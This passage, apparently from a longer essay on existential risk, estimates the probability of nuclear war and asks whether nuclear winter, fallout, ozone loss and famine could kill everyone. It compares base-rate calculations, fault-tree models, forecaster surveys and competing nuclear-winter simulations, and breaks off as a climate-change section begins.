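"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but acknowledges that this part of the argument is much more speculative. Its example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the extinction risk that year was more than four times the paper's upper limit for natural causes, which is 1 in 14,000 per year. The one-in-a-thousand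 figure is an assumption that the fossil record can't support.

### Would anyone be left to see a worse record?

One objection to inferring safety from a record of survival is that any species that studies its own past must have survived long enough to do so, however dangerous that past was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this selection effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. If science takes a long time to develop, anyone doing science will look back on a long history, even if most species like ours went extinct early.

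Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much difference this could make. They added a second random event to their model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own history, and counted only the cases in which that moment came before extinction. In the simplest version, the event occurs at a constant rate. Even if it is extremely unlikely in any given year, the limits in the table change little. The limit of 1 in 14,000 becomes about 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 becomes about 1 in 53,000.

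If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science typically took a million, nearly every species would die out before it had any scientists. The rare exceptions would have developed science unusually fast, within about 1,000 years, so their scientists would look back on a short history. Human scientists look back on at least 200,000 years, which is still strong evidence against a high rate of extinction.

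The reply fails if science can't come early. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, every species that developed it would see a 200,000-year record of survival, whatever the risk was, so the record would carry no information about that risk. The record can be almost as uninformative if many separate steps have to come before science. But to make a natural risk of 1 in 14,000 fit the record in this way, the researchers had to assume that science had less than a 0.02% chance of appearing in the first 100,000 years, which they found implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Although art isn't science, a gap that wide suggests that the timing of human development wasn't fixed.

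### The doomsday argument

A more ambitious approach is to predict humanity's future from the present generation's place in human history. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed this approach, which became known as the doomsday argument, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott published a related version in 1993.

More than 100 billion people have been born so far. If you think of yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live, you are about 1,000 times as likely to be among the first 100 billion or so if the eventual total is 200 billion as you are if it is 200 trillion. On that assumption, your place in the order of births is evidence that humanity will end relatively soon.

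The main reply is that the argument leaves out the fact that you exist at all, which is itself evidence. If 1,000 times as many people live in one future as in another, you have 1,000 times as many chances to be one of them. Counting that in favour of the larger future cancels the argument exactly. Philosophers call this principle the self-indication assumption. Many of them find it hard to accept because it also favours any theory with an enormous number of people in it, before anyone has looked at the evidence.

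Gott's version treats the present as a random moment in humanity's lifespan, but the probability it gives for extinction this century depends on whether that lifespan is measured in years or births. By years, a species that has lasted 200,000 years has about a 0.05% chance of ending within the next 100. Counting births instead raises the chance to around 10%, since another century at the current rate would add some 13 billion people to the 100 billion or so already born. The argument gives no basis for choosing between the two measures, though their results differ about 200-fold.

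### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, define nuclear war as a nuclear attack by one state on another. By that definition, there has been one nuclear war, in August 1945, and none in the 81 years since.

A simple way to turn such a record into a probability is a rule that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens on the next trial is

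(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If each year since 1945 is a trial, there have been no nuclear attacks (s = 0) in 81 trials (n = 81), so the chance of an attack next year is (0 + 1)/(81 + 2) = 1/83, or about 1.2%. The added 1 and 2 come from assuming that, before any evidence, every yearly probability from 0% to 100% was equally likely. Without some such assumption, 81 years without an attack would give a probability of zero, which can't be right when nine countries have prepared to carry one out.

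It is tempting to put 1.2% into the formula for converting yearly risks into century risks, and the answer is 70%. But that treats 1.2% as the known, fixed rate. Under Laplace's rule the rate is uncertain, and each further year of peace is a reason to lower it. The chance of getting through next year is 82/83, the chance of then getting through the following year is 83/84, and so on up to 181/182. When these fractions are multiplied together, almost everything cancels:

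82/83 × 83/84 × … × 181/182 = 82/182

That is a 45% chance of a century without a nuclear attack, and so a 55% chance of at least one.

Averaging the rates first made almost no difference over a century in the earlier example with two possible extinction rates, but it matters here because the rates are much higher. If the yearly risk of a nuclear attack is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2.3%, the risk over a century is 50%. Using the average yearly rate of 1.2% would instead give 70%. The results differ because an attack within the century is already close to certain at 2.3%, so a higher rate can add little to the total.

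The 55% estimate also depends on other assumptions, because 81 years of data are too few to outweigh them. The engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, starts the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955 rather than 1945. Using that date raises the yearly figure to 1.4% and the century figure to 58%. Counting 1945 as a year with a nuclear war doubles the original yearly figure to 2.4%. Another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high rates, halves the original yearly figure to 0.6% and lowers the century figure to about 33%.

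Baum and colleagues think that historical frequency is a poor guide to the probability of nuclear war. In 1945 the United States had the world's only nuclear weapons and could use them without fear of nuclear retaliation, which no country can do now. The danger also changes with politics, and several past incidents might have led to nuclear war. They also suspect that the true rate is higher than the record suggests because of a selection effect, since a large enough war would have left far fewer people, or none, to study the record. The size of this effect depends on how deadly such a war would be. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, there would be survivors to record nearly all of them, so the decades without one are mostly real evidence that the rate is low.

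The event in this calculation is also a very broad one, since a single bomb on a single military base would count.

### Near misses

During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to bring a Soviet submarine, the B-59, to the surface. They didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. According to others, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but the submarine was never close to firing.

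In 1995 Russian operators detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like an incoming nuclear missile. Baum and colleagues describe this as an incident in which Russia nearly launched nuclear weapons, but note that specialists disagree about such cases in general. Some historians and analysts argue that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, while the French strategist Bruno Tertrais argues that none has come close since the Second World War.

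That disagreement matters more than the number of incidents. Baum and colleagues collected 60, one of which was the Second World War. Applying Laplace's rule to the other 59 gives each new incident a 1.6% chance of turning into nuclear war. At about 0.8 incidents a year, the yearly risk is 1.3%, almost exactly the estimate from counting years without nuclear war. A longer list of near misses doesn't raise the estimate by itself, because each one is also evidence that incidents tend to end safely. Learning more from them requires judging how close each came to nuclear war, and even the basic facts of the B-59 incident are disputed.

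### Building the risk from its parts

Meltdowns at nuclear power stations are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them. Engineers instead break the accident into steps, estimate how often each step occurs, and combine the results in a diagram called a fault tree. This method helps with nuclear war because the early steps, such as false alarms and crises, have happened often enough to count.

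Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used this method for one kind of war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires what it believes is a counter-attack. They modelled three levels of alarm in the American system and assumed that Russia's works in much the same way:

1. One sensor system picks up a possible missile, and staff meet to check it. Between 1977 and 1983 this happened from 43 to 255 times a year.
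2. A second sensor system seems to confirm the attack, and a more senior conference follows. There were two of these a year in three of the seven years, and none in the other four.
3. The warning looks convincing enough to brief the president, who has to decide whether to launch before the missiles land.

A false alarm is more dangerous during a crisis, when leaders already expect the worst. Barrett and colleagues put the yearly chance of a new US–Russian crisis between 0% and 6%, with 2% the most likely value, and assumed it would last 13 to 30 days. They also included the possibility that one country would blame the other for a terrorist nuclear explosion.

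No president has launched in response to a top-level false warning, so there are no failures to count for the model's last steps. For those steps, the model uses the assumption behind Laplace's rule. It was run 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

The median estimate of the yearly chance of war by mistake was 0.9%, and the mean was 2%. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 0.02% to 7%. Ruling out any launch in calm periods cut the median to 0.3%.

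The top of that range is hard to believe, because if the yearly risk had been 7% ever since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without such a war would have been about 0.3%. At 2%, the chance would have been 19%, so avoiding war would not be surprising. Barrett and colleagues also point out that if false alarms are rarer than they assumed, fewer have ended safely, so their model treats each one as more dangerous. This statistical artefact cancels part of the benefit of better sensors in the model. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and broad trends than to any single figure. One such trend is that the modelled risk falls by about two-thirds if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have longer to find out that an alarm is false.

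In 2008, Hellman built a simpler model of a different route, in which a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis grows into a full-scale war. According to Baum and colleagues, he multiplied four numbers: 0.06 triggering events a year, a one-third chance that a trigger becomes a major crisis, a 10–50% chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10–50% chance that this use grows into full-scale war. The result is a 0.02–0.5% chance of such a war each year. The 25-fold spread comes entirely from the last two numbers, for which there is no historical record, and the rate of triggering events is based on only three cases.

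Both models leave out most of the ways a nuclear war could start. Baum and colleagues tried to cover all of them and arrived at 14 scenarios. In some, a state mistakenly believes it is under nuclear attack. In the rest, it knowingly strikes first because of a crisis, a conventional war of its own or a war it is supporting elsewhere. They chose not to estimate the probability of each scenario and add them up, because that would have needed "considerable guesswork". RAND, an American research organisation, has used fault trees to map three routes to inadvertent war, and noted that the United States doesn't appear to have a consistently used method for assessing that risk.

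### What specialists expected in 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters, starting in March 2024, for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The main question was how likely it is that, by 2045, the centenary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

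The specialists' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. A sample of the American public gave 10%.

Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 20% that at least one nuclear attack occurs over the same period. A specialist who accepts that base rate and answers 5% must think that about one in four such attacks would lead to more than 10 million deaths. More likely, many specialists think the base rate is too high. Those with lower estimates tended to stress that deterrence has worked for a long time and that most nuclear states will act rationally.

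Estimates from different methods are easier to compare as yearly rates, as long as the events stay in view:

| Source | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 81 years | any nuclear attack by one state on another | 1.2% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.9% (0.02–7%) |
| Hellman's 2008 model | all-out US–Russian war growing out of a crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
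| Specialists, 2024 | more than 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | more than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

The survey answers are at the low end, partly because only fairly large wars count. But the forecasters weren't very sensitive to size. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, by 2050. That probability was higher than in the 2024 survey, even though the threshold was 80 times as large and the period only a little longer. The groups weren't identical and two years had passed, but both sets of answers can hardly be right. This suggests that differences of a factor of two or so between such surveys mean very little.

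The median participant spent nine hours on the main survey and a follow-up about policy. But few participants came from East Asia, eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the most likely wars would start. Most of the evidence that superforecasters are accurate also comes from questions about the next one to six months rather than the next 21 years.

The conditional answers may be more useful. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, though the specialists gave only a 5% chance of that fighting by 2030. They gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, which would roughly double the risk, and the same chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons, which would raise it by half. They thought the danger was spread fairly evenly across Europe, Taiwan, Korea, South Asia and the Middle East.

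### Conditions in 2026

Laplace's rule treats 2026 like any other year since 1945, though most people who follow nuclear policy would not. New START, the American–Russian arms treaty, ended in February as expected. Moscow had offered to keep to the limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian daily Kommersant six months later. Lewis and Stein (2026) noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms-control podcast, that the two countries had no agreed limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. They also mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August.

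The number of warheads available for use has grown only slightly so far. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that nine countries held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were available for use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China had about 620 warheads and is expanding its force. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The end of New START also ended the official declarations that helped researchers check these numbers.

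Two wars involve nuclear-armed states directly. Russia is still fighting in Ukraine, and the United States has been in conflict with Iran. Both Ukraine and Iran have suffered strikes on nuclear infrastructure, according to Global Issues' *LIVE* (2026), a UN News report from September. The strikes took place in two of the regions that worried the 2024 participants, though they weren't nuclear attacks. In August the head of the UN warned that the world was in its most dangerous nuclear era in decades (Massoud, *World in most dangerous nuclear era in decades, UN chief warns*, 2026).

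On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Their declaration didn't mention Ukraine or Iran. The median participant in the 2024 survey said that summits between adversaries would make no difference to the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

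## Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

Nuclear explosions kill people through blast, fire and radiation. A large war could also kill people on other continents, because smoke from burning cities could cool the planet, damage the ozone layer and ruin harvests. The argument that nuclear war could cause human extinction depends almost entirely on these worldwide effects.

CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) announces a lecture by Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter. According to the announcement, nuclear explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, "approaching the population of the planet".

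### Blast and fire

The Hiroshima bomb released about as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT (15 kilotons) and burned about 13 km² of the city. Many modern warheads are several times as powerful. The largest war scenario in a 2022 famine study by Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues involves 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each. They hit targets in seven countries and kill 360 million people directly, about 5% of the 6.7 billion people in the model.

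Firing every nuclear weapon on Earth would not directly kill anywhere near everyone. If all 12,187 existing warheads had a yield of 100 kilotons, all detonated, and the burned area grew in proportion to the yield, they would burn about 1.1 million km², or 0.7% of the world's land. Because cities also cover little land, such an attack could destroy a great many of them, but billions of people live elsewhere.

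A real war would probably involve fewer warheads. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) assumes that countries would use about half their stockpiles and keep the rest to defend themselves against other countries. All of its war scenarios take place in the Northern Hemisphere.

### Fallout

An explosion at or near the ground sweeps up soil and pulverised buildings, which become radioactive and drift downwind. The larger particles fall within about a day and can kill people well outside the blast zone. An explosion high enough above the ground lifts almost no heavy debris and causes little local fallout. The explosions that spread fire most widely are this high, so attackers face a trade-off between fire and local fallout.

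Fresh fallout also weakens quickly. Seven hours after an explosion, it is about a tenth as radioactive as it was after one hour, and after two days it is about a hundredth as radioactive. People with solid shelter and a few weeks of supplies can avoid most of the dose.

The finest particles travel much further. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulation in which radioactive material clings to soot high in the atmosphere. About 40% of the long-lived material eventually lands in the Southern Hemisphere, so no region would entirely escape contamination. But this material releases its radiation slowly and would be spread thinly over half the planet, so it would probably cause additional cancers over decades rather than kill whole populations.

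### From burning cities to a cold planet

According to *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008), Paul Crutzen and John Birks first proposed that fires after a global nuclear war would fill the lower atmosphere with smoke. In 1983 Toon, Turco and their colleagues calculated that smoke from cities could reach the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, and cool the whole world for much longer than smoke lower down. They called the result "nuclear winter".

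Early models predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer, according to Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025). Larger studies later in the 1980s found less extreme cold, but still supported the view that a superpower war would cause catastrophic cooling. The world then had some 70,000 nuclear weapons, nearly six times today's number.

The theory mattered to military strategy from the start. The astronomer Carl Sagan, a member of the 1983 team, argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker's own climate. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller didn't deny that cooling was possible, but thought there were too many unknowns to be sure. Interest in the theory faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when researchers began to model wars between smaller nuclear powers.

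For a nuclear winter to cause famine, a whole chain of events has to happen:

1. Warheads hit cities or industrial areas. Isolated missile silos have much less around them to burn.
2. The flash of heat ignites buildings and their contents, and the blast starts more fires. The amount of smoke depends on how much fuel there is and how much of it burns.
3. The fires merge into a firestorm, a single mass of flame with a powerful rising column of hot air. Experience from the Second World War suggests that this takes at least 1.3 km² of burning ground, half the buildings alight at once, 40 kg of fuel per square metre and winds below 3.6 metres a second.
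4. The column carries soot above most of the weather. Rain soon washes out soot that stays lower down.
5. Sunlight heats the dark soot, which warms the air around it and makes it rise further. In the stratosphere, soot can stay up for years because there is no rain.
6. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the land cools and rainfall declines.
7. Growing seasons shorten and harvests fail.

The National Academies study describes scientists' understanding of the climate system as relatively robust. Scientists know less about how countries would use their weapons, how modern cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Knowledge is therefore weakest near the start and end of the causal chain, and the uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next.

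The cooling depends heavily on the amount of soot. In the simulations Xia's team used, 5 teragrams (Tg, or million tonnes) of soot cool the world's cropland by up to 1.5°C, while 150 Tg cool it by up to 14.8°C. The cold is worst in the first two years and lasts for more than a decade. For comparison, the world as a whole was about 5°C colder during the last ice age.

Such cold would be deadly in many places, but coasts and islands would stay milder than the interiors of continents because the oceans lose heat slowly. Cooling threatens people everywhere mainly by reducing food production.

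### The dispute over firestorms

Much of the scientific argument concerns one hypothetical war, in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities. In *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), the atmospheric scientist G. D. Hess compared two studies that reached opposite conclusions about it. Researchers from two American universities and the National Center for Atmospheric Research published the first in 2014. The second, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018), came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons.

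| | University group | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | estimated from population density | taken from a suburb of Atlanta |
| Soot | 5 Tg | 3.7 Tg |
| Height of the soot | set by the researchers at about 9–13.5 km | simulated, mostly below 12 km |
| Time for soot to fall to 37% of the original amount | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
| Effect on climate | severe, for more than a decade | small, for up to five years |

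The two groups used the same climate model. When Reisner and colleagues placed 5 million tonnes (5 Tg) of soot in the upper troposphere, they got cooling similar to the university group's. The groups disagree mainly about the fires, especially how high they would lift the soot. Their estimates of the total amount of soot differ by only about a quarter.

Each group's work has a weakness. The university researchers didn't simulate the fires. They chose the height of the soot to match simulations of smoke from the bombing of Hamburg and from a wildfire in Canada. The weather layer is about 11 km deep over Hamburg but 16–19 km deep over India and Pakistan, so soot there must rise further to get above the rain. The Los Alamos researchers did simulate the fires, but in a place with little to burn.

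Alan Robock of Rutgers, a member of the university group, and his colleagues set out their objections to the Los Alamos simulation in 2019. They calculated that its target area held 1.4 kg of fuel per square metre, while a firestorm needs 40 kg. Every Indian and Pakistani urban area in their own scenario had more than ten times as much fuel as Los Alamos had assumed. They also objected that the simulated air was dry, which left out the heat that moisture releases when it condenses in a rising plume and that can push smoke higher. The simulation also covered only 40 minutes, whereas the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for many hours.

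In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues accepted that their fire hadn't become a firestorm, but argued that one would be unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because concrete buildings dominate there. Collapsed concrete can smother a fire and leave it smouldering. They ran more simulations with heavier fuel loads, including one at 40 kg per square metre and another at 720 kg. They defended the short simulation by arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes early. They had also assumed that all the burned fuel turned into soot, which is an upper limit. They agreed that moisture needed more research.

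*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), a study from Lawrence Livermore, helps explain how the two groups could get such different results. Its researchers modelled the fire plumes separately and found that the outcome depended on the amount of fuel. They compared fuel loads of 10 and 160 kg per square metre, and with the heavier load the effects on climate lasted about four years. This supports the university group's view that fires in a dense city could affect the climate, but suggests a shorter disruption than that group expects.

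The Livermore result also complicates the political side of the dispute. Ross points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. Ross thinks institutional interests have influenced both sides' judgement. That is a reason to want independent checks, but it doesn't settle factual questions such as how much fuel there is in Karachi.

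Past fires provide only limited evidence. Hiroshima had a firestorm but Nagasaki didn't, probably because Nagasaki's terrain is uneven. Smoke from the 2017 Canadian wildfires rose into the stratosphere as sunlight heated it, which supports the fifth link in the chain. But recent large wildfires put at most about 0.02 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the 5 Tg in the imagined war.

A comment on the forum post *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* argues that the Los Alamos and Rutgers results can't simply be averaged, because only one of them includes firestorms. If firestorms do lift soot as high as the Rutgers group expects, the commenter suggests, perhaps 100 of them would be enough for a serious nuclear winter. A war with thousands of warheads could start that many even if most explosions didn't cause one. The Los Alamos study covered only 100 small bombs, so it can't rule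 this out.

### What the National Academies concluded

In legislation for 2021, Congress asked for an independent review of the environmental effects of nuclear war, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. The committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling: a war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, a smaller one with 400, a regional war with 150, and a single explosion.

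According to its summary, the National Academies study did no quantitative modelling of its own and did not estimate how particular wars would affect the climate or how many people would die. The committee's instructions also excluded fallout. It concluded that missing data and untested models make it impossible to predict the precise consequences of any given war. It called for several research groups to run the same scenarios and compare their results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

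The study therefore doesn't settle the argument between Los Alamos and the universities. Ross notes that the committee mostly avoided judging which studies were more credible. The studies it reviewed had largely similar findings that a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere would cause substantial cooling, but they differed on whether that much soot would get there.

The highest estimates of famine still depend on the choice of scenario, because they assume 4,400 warheads. If soot increased in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 Tg of soot instead of 150 Tg. The committee also wanted modellers to use a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets, which would probably lower the figure further. But it warned that the real number of explosions could be considerably higher or lower than in its scenarios.

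A United Nations panel is examining the physical and social effects of nuclear war, the first such UN study since 1988. Ross expected its report in 2027, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War*, published in November 2026, describes the panel's work as still under way.

### Ozone and ultraviolet light

Soot warms the stratosphere, which speeds up the chemical reactions that destroy ozone. Nitrogen oxides from the fireballs and chlorine from burning cities destroy more of it. With less ozone, more of the sun's ultraviolet light reaches the ground.

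Estimates of the ozone loss vary widely, even for the same 5 Tg of soot. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 study that found a loss of about 25% and a 2025 study that found about 40% after including chlorine and bromine. *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion* (Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues, 2026) estimates a loss of about 12%.

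Zhuo and colleagues also found that the location of the war matters. An India–Pakistan war with 5 Tg of soot did at least as much damage to the ozone layer as a US–Russia war with 16 Tg. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, attributes this to air currents in the tropics, which lift pollutants higher, keep them up longer and spread them more widely. Ultraviolet levels rose by up to 30% even in tropical areas.

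After a larger war, ultraviolet light would first fall and then rise above normal. In the 150 Tg simulation that Xu and colleagues used, soot blocks so much sunlight that the ultraviolet light responsible for most sunburn falls by about 90% within six months. Meanwhile, ozone continues to decline, with losses of up to 75%. As the soot clears, ultraviolet light rises to about 40% above normal eight or nine years after the war. The UV index in the tropics exceeds 35, and the World Health Organization calls anything above 11 "extreme".

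The direct effect of ultraviolet light on people is small compared with the other dangers. Xu and colleagues estimate 5,300 to 9,800 additional skin cancer deaths in the first 10 to 15 years after the 5 Tg war, and up to 75,000 over the following century. Skin cancer killed about 72,000 people in 2000 alone. After the 150 Tg war, they expect about 8,500 fewer skin cancer deaths in the first 15 years because of the initial darkness. These figures exclude deaths from the war itself and from famine. They also assume that people don't change their habits, though survivors could cover their skin or stay indoors around midday.

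Damage to crops and animals could be more serious, but Xu and colleagues didn't quantify it. After a large war, the damage would come just as temperatures were recovering and survivors were trying to rebuild their farms.

### Famine

Xia and colleagues estimated how many people would go without food after six wars. They fed simulated changes in temperature, rain and sunlight into models of crops and fisheries, then compared the remaining food in each country with what its people needed. The first five wars are between India and Pakistan. The last is between Russia and the United States and its allies, and also involves attacks on China.

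| Soot | Warheads | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 × 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 × 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 × 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 × 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 × 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 × 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

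These are the sources of two widely repeated figures, more than 2 billion deaths from an India–Pakistan war and more than 5 billion from a US–Russia war. The first figure applies only to the two largest India–Pakistan cases. The larger of these assumes 500 warheads, probably more than the two countries have today.

The second figure depends on the 150 Tg of soot. Zhuo and colleagues assumed only 16 Tg for a US–Russia war, about a tenth as much. Soot spreads around the world wherever it is released, so the 16 Tg row gives a rough idea of the resulting famine, in which about 0.9 billion people would go hungry instead of 5.3 billion. The choice of soot estimate alone changes the death toll almost sixfold, before any assumptions about farming.

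The assumptions about food matter as well. Xia's team assumed that:

- international trade in food stops completely
- people eat half the grain that would have gone to livestock, and farmers use the other half to keep some animals
- people use up all stored food in the first year
- each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day, and the rest get nothing.

The first assumption is pessimistic, although governments might well ban exports when their own harvests failed. If countries shared all food equally, wasted none at home and fed people all the grain now given to livestock, everyone would have enough even in the 47 Tg case. Hardly anyone expects that much cooperation after a nuclear war, but the calculation shows that who starved would depend largely on politics in all but the largest case.

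The fourth assumption is optimistic, because real governments would not ration food so efficiently. The study also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damage to infrastructure, ultraviolet light and radioactive contamination, all of which could make things worse. But it also left out hardier crops, greenhouses and new sources of food, which could help, and it did not subtract the people killed in the war from the number needing food.

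In the 150 Tg case, food supplies fall by about 99% in the United States, Russia and China, but by about 65% in India. Most countries could keep less than a quarter of their people alive to the end of year 2. The calculation still leaves about a billion survivors worldwide after the 360 million direct deaths and the famine deaths, a loss of roughly 85% of humanity. Rodriguez judged extinction very unlikely even after a loss of 90%.

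The count stops at the end of year 2, but harvests are lowest in years 3 and 4, at about a tenth of normal, so more people could starve then. But a tenth of the world's harvest could feed hundreds of millions of people. The estimate of a billion survivors would have to be 100,000 times too high for only 10,000 people to survive.

### Why some people would probably survive

The survivors wouldn't be spread evenly. Australia does unusually well in the famine model because it depends heavily on wheat, and its wheat harvest falls only slightly or even increases. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. The 150 Tg scenario assumes that neither country is a target, but Australia hosts American military facilities that an enemy might want to destroy. Refugees could also strain food supplies in both countries.

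*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines which frost-resistant crops could feed New Zealand's whole population if all trade stopped, including trade with Australia. It leaves out the extra food available from milk powder and frozen meat awaiting export. Feeding everyone is much harder than avoiding extinction. Even if nine in ten New Zealanders died, about half a million would remain, not counting survivors in other countries.

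Changes in rainfall could make other apparent refuges less safe, because farmers who escaped the worst cold could still lose the rains they rely on. In *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues (2026) simulated a war between Russia and Ukraine and found that its soot pushed the tropical rain belt 2–6° south and delayed the climate's recovery. The effects lasted about six years.

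People could also produce food that needs little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from wood or other plant fibre, and protein from microbes that feed on gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* describes balanced diets made from such foods for a 150 Tg winter. It also describes large uncertainties about how much industry, energy and trade would survive. Building enough factories to feed billions in a year or two may be unrealistic, but a few thousand people would need far less.

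These results fit Toby Ord's remark that scientists know of no way for today's arsenals to cause extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, also concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Whether it could do so indirectly, by leaving survivors unable to recover, is a separate question. The argument that humanity would survive the direct effects is strong because a great many people remain alive even in the university group's worst case, so it doesn't depend on the Los Alamos researchers being right.

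### Reasons not to be complacent

The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago gives some reason to take Toon's upper estimate seriously. That impact also darkened the sky, and about 75% of known species died out. Toon describes its effects as physically similar to those of a nuclear war but more extreme. The comparison makes human extinction imaginable, but humans, unlike dinosaurs, can store food, make clothes, heat buildings and move to better places. A death toll "approaching the population of the planet" could also leave many millions of survivors.

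The models might also be wrong about something that affects every refuge at once. Most simulations of the larger wars come from a small group of researchers, several of whom worked on both the famine study and the 2026 work on skin cancer. If the underlying climate simulation is wrong, the error would affect both results, and it could make them overstate or understate the harm.

The main argument for the higher estimates of extinction risk is that the models could be wrong. In the 2022 tournament, the nuclear specialists' answers implied about a 7% chance that a nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. None of the modelling produces an outcome close to that. Anyone who accepts 7% must put a lot of weight on effects the models leave out, a long decline after the war, or much more destructive weapons.

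Toon warns that the number of usable warheads is growing, and Ord's reassurance covers only today's arsenals. More warheads wouldn't cause proportionally more cooling because, as the National Academies committee points out, once smoke is thick enough, adding more may block little more sunlight. A larger war could still put soot over more targets and keep the skies dark for longer.

Somebody could also build a weapon to kill everyone. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described hydrogen bombs designed to produce as much long-lived fallout as possible. One version would have a cobalt casing, which the explosion would turn into radioactive cobalt-60. Its radioactivity halves every 5.3 years, so a few weeks in a shelter wouldn't be enough. No country is known to have built such a weapon, and wind and rain would spread the cobalt unevenly, perhaps leaving some places habitable. The evidence that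 people would survive a war with today's warheads is of little use in judging whether they would survive one with weapons like these.

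## Could climate change kill everyone?

Greenhouse gases slow the escape of heat from the Earth, so the planet warms until it again loses as much energy as it absorbs. Warming had reached 1.3°C in 2024, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), which lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe last summer among the effects of climate change. To cause human extinction, climate change would have to be far more severe, making every region unlivable, including those that are now too cold for most people.

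Ord splits the problem into three steps: how much carbon people emit, how much warming that carbon causes, and how much damage the warming does.

### Emissions

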